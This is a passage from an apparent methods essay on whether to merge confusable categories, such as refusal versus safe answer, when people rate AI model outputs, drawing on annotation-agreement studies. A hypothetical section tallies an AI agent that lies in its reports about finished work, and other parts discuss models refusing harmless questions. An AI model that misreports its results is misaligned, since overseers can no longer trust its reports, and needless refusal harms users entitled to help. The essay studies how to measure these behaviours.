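| New version | 72 | 18 | 10 | 1.76 | 28% | 10% |

The new version looks safer by its mean rating and by the harm rate with a cut at 3, but it produces five times as many extremely harmful responses. Reporting the harm rate at every cut would show both the improvement and this increase.

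## Deciding whether two confusable categories can be merged

Some merger will nearly always raise kappa, and most mergers lose information about something. Whether to merge two categories therefore depends on why raters confuse them and on what the evaluator would no longer be able to see. The decision can follow six steps:

1. Find out which pairs of categories raters confuse, and which raters confuse them.
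2. Read the disputed items, and check whether a clearer definition or more evidence settles them.
3. Ask whether anyone would act differently on the two categories.
4. Test whether the categories have different causes or consequences.
5. Check whether the models being compared differ in their mix of the two.
6. Merge the categories, keep them apart or restructure them.

If steps 3 to 5 show no difference between the categories, merging them does little harm. A difference at any of these steps is a reason to keep the distinction in some form, even if raters apply it badly.

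### Which raters confuse which categories

The first step is to count how often two raters chose each pair of categories for the same item and compare those counts with what chance would produce. In *Identifying Purpose Behind Electoral Tweets* (2013), annotators chose among eleven purposes for each political tweet, and much of the confusion involved a catch-all label, "to criticize, but none of the above". Annotators seem to have used it when a message was unclear, so a rule about when to use it would be a better first remedy than a merger. Grouping the purposes into broad classes such as "favour" and "oppose" for the analysis reduced the confusion, but annotators still sometimes disagreed about whether a tweet was for or against its subject.

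The confusion may come from only some of the raters. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examined a dataset in which 82 people chose from 27 emotions. Some raters often gave a text both labels of a similar pair, such as anger and annoyance, while others kept the two apart, even after allowing for how many labels each person used. The same rater could combine one pair and separate another. If a few people cause most of the confusion, retraining them takes less work than changing the categories, and merging the categories would discard a distinction that everyone else applies consistently.

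The same paper shows that two confused pairs can need different treatment. Two annotators labelled sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three emotions each. When the first annotator chose anger, the second chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual, and each also tended to give both labels to the same sentence. Those sentences probably express both emotions. When the first chose fear, the second chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, but neither often gave both labels to the same sentence. Fear and anticipation therefore look like competing readings of the same passage. A third annotator labelled only 184 of the 1,677 sentences, and much of that person's apparent disagreement with the others came from blank entries, which merging categories could not fix.

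Another useful check is whether the confusion changes over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, split between "negative" and "neutral" 1,448 times, more than three times as often as between any other two labels. The paper attributes this to indirect and ironic political comment, and recommends keeping the disputed tweets. But the confusion grew in later batches, which suggests that annotators had also become less careful. Merging the two labels would have hidden both this change and the disagreement over indirect and ironic tweets.

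### Whether the confusion can be repaired

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and traced disagreements to the text, the guidelines or the annotators. In one item, people disagreed about whether a venue that squeezed in 40,000 people "doesn't hold many people". The text caused that disagreement, because "many" has no fixed meaning. In other items, the guidelines didn't specify what time a statement referred to, and one more rule could settle those disagreements.

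Rewriting a definition after every dispute soon fills a rubric with exceptions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares language models' labels with reference labels, usefully limits revisions by having reviewers change a rule only if the same fault in its wording recurs in most of the disputed cases they read. Reviewers record other problems, such as inconsistent reference labels, without changing the rule.

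Clearer definitions can make it possible to keep two confusable categories separate. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified how language models decline requests. They distinguished refusals that cite the provider's policy from refusals that call the request wrong, two categories that overlap, by where the model places responsibility for refusing. They revised their definitions after each of three pilot rounds of 20 to 25 responses. Two members of the team then coded 100 new responses and agreed on every one, both about whether the model complied and about the reason it gave. This shows that the distinction is usable, but people who write a rubric understand it better than hired raters will, so crowd workers might not apply it equally well.

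Asking graders a narrower question can also help. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that a small language model had labelled as refusals, deciding only whether each contained a substantive answer. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.976. An automated check validated against their answers suggested that 36.5% of the nearly 219,000 "refusals" in the full study were probably not refusals. Since the reviewers agreed so closely, many such errors may come from a poor grader rather than an unclear boundary between categories.

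Other confusion comes from missing evidence. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of implied meanings, reports that its annotators most often mixed up anger, surprise and sadness, which it describes as hard to separate without richer context. Raters who see only a chatbot's last message may likewise be unable to tell a refusal from a safe answer to an earlier question.

When raters label refusals, the remaining disagreement is mostly about partial compliance. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three researchers labeled responses and each pair agreed on 90% to 95% of them. The disputed examples in the paper are ambiguous cases of partial compliance. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 for identifying explicit refusals, but 0.49 to 0.61 for a label that depended on separating substantive help from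 cautious partial compliance. Merging all refusals with all safe answers would remove the disagreement about these intermediate cases, but it would also discard many labels that raters agree on.

### Whether the difference matters

Whether two categories call for different action depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer needs to make a chatbot less cautious if it refuses harmless medical questions, but not if it answers them safely. Someone who only wants to know how often a model gives out dangerous instructions can merge refusals and safe answers. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) takes roughly this approach. Its grader first checks for usable help towards a harmful goal. If there is none, it labels both explicit refusals and effective safe redirections as "refusal".

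That label would be a misleading measure of overcaution, as would the harmlessness scale in *Pragma-VL* (2026), which runs from −2 to 2 and scores both a bare refusal and an ordinary safe answer as 0. Studies also define "refusal" differently. One rubric in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) counts a response that only offers alternatives as a full refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and counts those that safely correct a harmful premise as safe compliance. Refusal rates from the two are therefore not comparable. Merging the wrong categories can even reverse a finding. Maddula (2026) points out in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* that a measure with only two outcomes would count a model's failure to understand a request as improved safety.

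The evaluator can test directly whether the two categories have different causes or consequences. They might explain a legitimate purpose to the model and see whether its refusals turn into answers, or ask again and compare how often refusals and safe answers are followed by harmful details. A small sample can easily miss a large difference, so these tests need enough data to show that any difference is small. If 30 refusals and 30 safe answers are each followed by harmful details 40% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference is still about 25 points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points either way takes about 185 of each. Mislabelled items also make the categories look more alike. If the two are equally common and raters swap 30% of the labels, a true difference of 40 points will appear as 16.

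### Two models with the same harm rate

Suppose two models answer the same prompts.

| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Merged: not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Model Y | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |

Merging refusals with safe answers makes the models identical, although Y helps three times as many users safely. An evaluator might still defend the merger because raters confuse the two labels. Suppose raters always recognise harmful answers, but label 30% of refusals as safe answers and 30% of safe answers as refusals. The measured refusal rates for X and Y are then

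$$0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.48 \qquad 0.20 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.32$$

The gap shrinks from 40 points to 16. With 500 responses from each model and one label per response, the smaller gap has a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval of 10 to 22 points. These figures leave out differences between raters. If two raters make such swaps independently, their kappa on the responses that aren't harmful is only 0.16. Even so, labels that look almost useless for classifying a single response can still show a clear difference between the models.

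The next table shows the size of this effect. The last column gives the number of responses per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Labels swapped | X's measured refusal rate | Y's measured refusal rate | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 20 |
| 30% | 48% | 32% | 145 |
| 40% | 44% | 36% | 585 |
| 45% | 42% | 38% | 2,350 |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | No number is enough |

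All of this assumes that raters make the same errors with both models, which could easily be false. One model might begin its safe answers with an apology, which makes them look like refusals, while the other might pad its refusals with friendly advice, which makes them look like answers. Suppose both models actually refuse 40% of prompts and answer 40% safely.

| | Refusals labelled as safe answers | Safe answers labelled as refusals | Measured refusal rate |
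|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 30% | 48% |
| Model Y | 30% | 10% | 32% |

These are the same figures as in the first example, but here the models behave identically. Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. If X refuses 60% of prompts and Y refuses 20%, as before, both measured refusal rates will be 40% if raters mislabel 40% of X's refusals and 20% of its safe answers, but 20% of Y's refusals and 40% of its safe answers. Collecting more responses does not fix either problem.

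To fix this, careful reviewers can audit each model separately by relabeling a random sample of its responses without knowing which model wrote them. If the reviewers are accurate, 100 responses per model would be enough to measure the original 40-point gap to within about 12 points, without assuming anything about the ordinary raters. The audit would also show whether the ordinary raters' errors differ between models.

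A merged category can hide the difference between a refusal and a harmless answer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* placed both in its lowest harm level, "not at all harmful". Its raters also flagged generic refusals such as "I can't help with that", so those refusals can be separated from the harmless answers.

| Share of ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all harmful | 80.8% | 73.4% | 80.9% |
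| of which generic refusals | 62.8% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| of which other responses | 17.9% | 73.0% | 79.5% |
| Mildly to extremely harmful | 19.2% | 26.6% | 19.1% |

GPT-4o looks as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly because it refused. Excluding ratings of generic refusal, 52% of GPT-4o's ratings and 19% of Claude's indicated at least mild harm. The comparison is rough because the two models had different raters, and the prompts that GPT-4o didn't refuse may not be typical. Still, a developer who wanted GPT-4o to refuse less would need to know how harmful its answers were.

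The paper attributes the Claude models' low harm scores to high refusal rates, but its counts of flagged refusals don't support this. In the first phase, GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus both had more flagged refusals than Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the second, the flagged refusal rate was about 40% for Qwen Omni and 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Raters may have flagged only bare refusals and counted refusals with an explanation as harmless responses. If so, the paper's claim could be right, but we can't confirm it from the flags. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model refusal as a separate outcome, and recommend doing so.

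It would also be risky to assume equal error rates in that study, because raters gave exactly the same harm score 79% of the time for GPT-4o and 46% for Pixtral 12B. Some of that gap comes from the models' different mixes of responses.

### Lies, mistakes and omissions

Merging categories can hide more in an honesty evaluation. In a hypothetical example, two versions of an AI agent each write 200 reports on finished work, and raters put each faulty report in exactly one category.

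| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 4 | 22 |
| Mistake | 30 | 8 |
| Serious omission, but nothing false | 16 | 20 |
| Merged: "inaccurate" | 50 | 50 |

The merged rate is 25% for both versions, so it doesn't show that the new version makes far fewer mistakes and tells more than five times as many lies. The developer could reduce mistakes by giving the agent better tools, and omissions by requiring it to list every failed test, but neither change would stop an agent that lies about results it has seen. The categories also have different consequences, because a manager can guard against honest mistakes by asking the agent to check its work, but a lying agent may repeat the lie.

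The distinction between lies and mistakes passes steps 3 to 5 easily, but step 2 is difficult because raters often can't tell from one transcript whether an agent meant to mislead. That is a reason to redefine the categories by whether a false statement contradicts information the agent had received, which raters can check. "Lie" could become "false, and the agent had information to the contrary", and "mistake" could become "false, and the agent had no information to the contrary". The first category would then include some mistakes where the agent overlooked a result. This limited merger is justified because no rater could separate those mistakes from lies on the available evidence.

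The label "inaccurate" also fits omissions poorly, because a report that leaves out a serious failure may contain no inaccurate statement. Raters who saw only "accurate" and "inaccurate" would probably mark many of the omissions accurate. If they did so for all of them, the rates would be 17% for the old version and 15% for the new one, and the update would look like a slight improvement. Merging the categories on the rating form can therefore give different results from merging them in the analysis.

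### When merging is the right choice

The case for merging two categories is clearest when they mean the same thing. For example, no user of the labels loses anything if "refusal" and "declined to answer" become one category. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has some categories that are synonyms or so close in meaning that labellers thoroughly mixed them up. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) merged these categories, which affected about 0.04% of the images.

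A second case is a distinction that no rater can apply, even with training, a clear rule and all the available evidence. Labels from such a distinction resemble the 50% row in the table of swapped labels. The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) suggests considering merging categories if agreement on one stays low through several rounds, or if both the annotators and a model trained on their labels confuse the two. The model's confusion is only weak further evidence, because the model learned from the annotators' labels. The handbook also mentions dropping a problem category or absorbing it into another. Dropping one is risky in a safety evaluation, since the responses in it still need a category.

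Categories can also be too rare to estimate. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 96% of 500 responses overall, but on only 49% for "partial refusal", which made up about a tenth of the sample. Those labels support few conclusions about partial refusals, so it would be reasonable to merge partial and full refusals for the main result. A category with two cases in 500 is even harder to estimate, because its true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%. But a serious category shouldn't be merged only because it is rare. Usable instructions for a weapon, for example, should keep their own label however few there are, and the evaluator can report the count without claiming a precise rate.

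Merging also lets raters work faster, because they have fewer choices, and a broad category such as "not harmful" is easier to compare between studies that define refusal differently. These are good reasons to report a merged figure, but not to stop collecting ratings in the separate categories.

### Simplifying without losing the labels

There are several ways to make rating easier or results simpler while keeping the distinction.

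| Approach | How it works for refusals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Ask whether the response is harmful, then whether it gives any of the requested help | Takes longer; an error at the first step can carry over to the second |
| Hierarchical labels | Put "refusal" and "safe answer" under "not harmful" | Every item must fit the same tree |
| Several labels per item | Let a response be both a refusal and a safe answer | Some raters use many more labels than others |
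| Merging in the analysis | Collect both labels and add them together later | Raters still have to make the difficult distinction |

Two-step questions suit refusals best, because raters can agree that a response is harmless while disagreeing about whether it helped. The evaluator can report agreement on each question. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* uses a similar design, with separate fields for harmfulness, refusal and helpfulness, though a language model grades the responses. Under that scheme, models X and Y would have the same harm rate and very different refusal rates.

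Hierarchical labels let an evaluator report results at whatever level of detail the raters can apply reliably. Li and colleagues first record whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all. If it didn't comply, they also record the reason and the wording, including whether the model provided a useful alternative. An evaluator who distrusts these finer labels can use the top level alone. Raters can still disagree about the top level, as with the tweets that annotators placed on opposite sides.

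Letting annotators choose several labels per item works well when categories overlap. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that the two main annotators of the Hemingway text gave the same first emotion to 42% of sentences but shared at least one emotion on 62%. Part of the increase is automatic, because people who choose more labels have more chances to match. Jiang and de Marneffe trained models to predict labels, comparing this approach with adding a fourth category, "Complicated", for disputed items. The models that could choose several labels recovered more of the possible interpretations. The "Complicated" category also doesn't show which labels were in dispute.

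Merging categories during analysis is the safest default. The evaluator should choose the merger before comparing the models and publish the unmerged results as well, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the version that favours a particular model. The stored data should include each rater's labels, not just the totals. Öhman and colleagues illustrate why with two cases, each involving three annotators. In one, the first annotator chooses fear and anticipation, the second chooses fear, and the third finds no emotion. In the other, the first two choose fear and the third chooses anticipation. Both cases give fear two votes and anticipation one, but only in the second does anyone choose anticipation instead of fear. Missing answers also need their own code so that they aren't counted as judgements that no emotion is present.

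If raters see only the merged category, the evaluator can't recover the original categories from their ratings. For example, if raters label 80% of responses "not harmful", a category that includes refusals, the refusal rate could be anything from 0% to 80%. The evaluator also can't work out how often raters would have confused the two original labels, or whether their errors would have differed between models. If the responses still exist, people can grade them again, but this costs as much as grading them the first time, and new raters may apply the categories differently. If raters use the original categories instead, the evaluator can merge the stored labels in seconds and separate them again to answer a new question.
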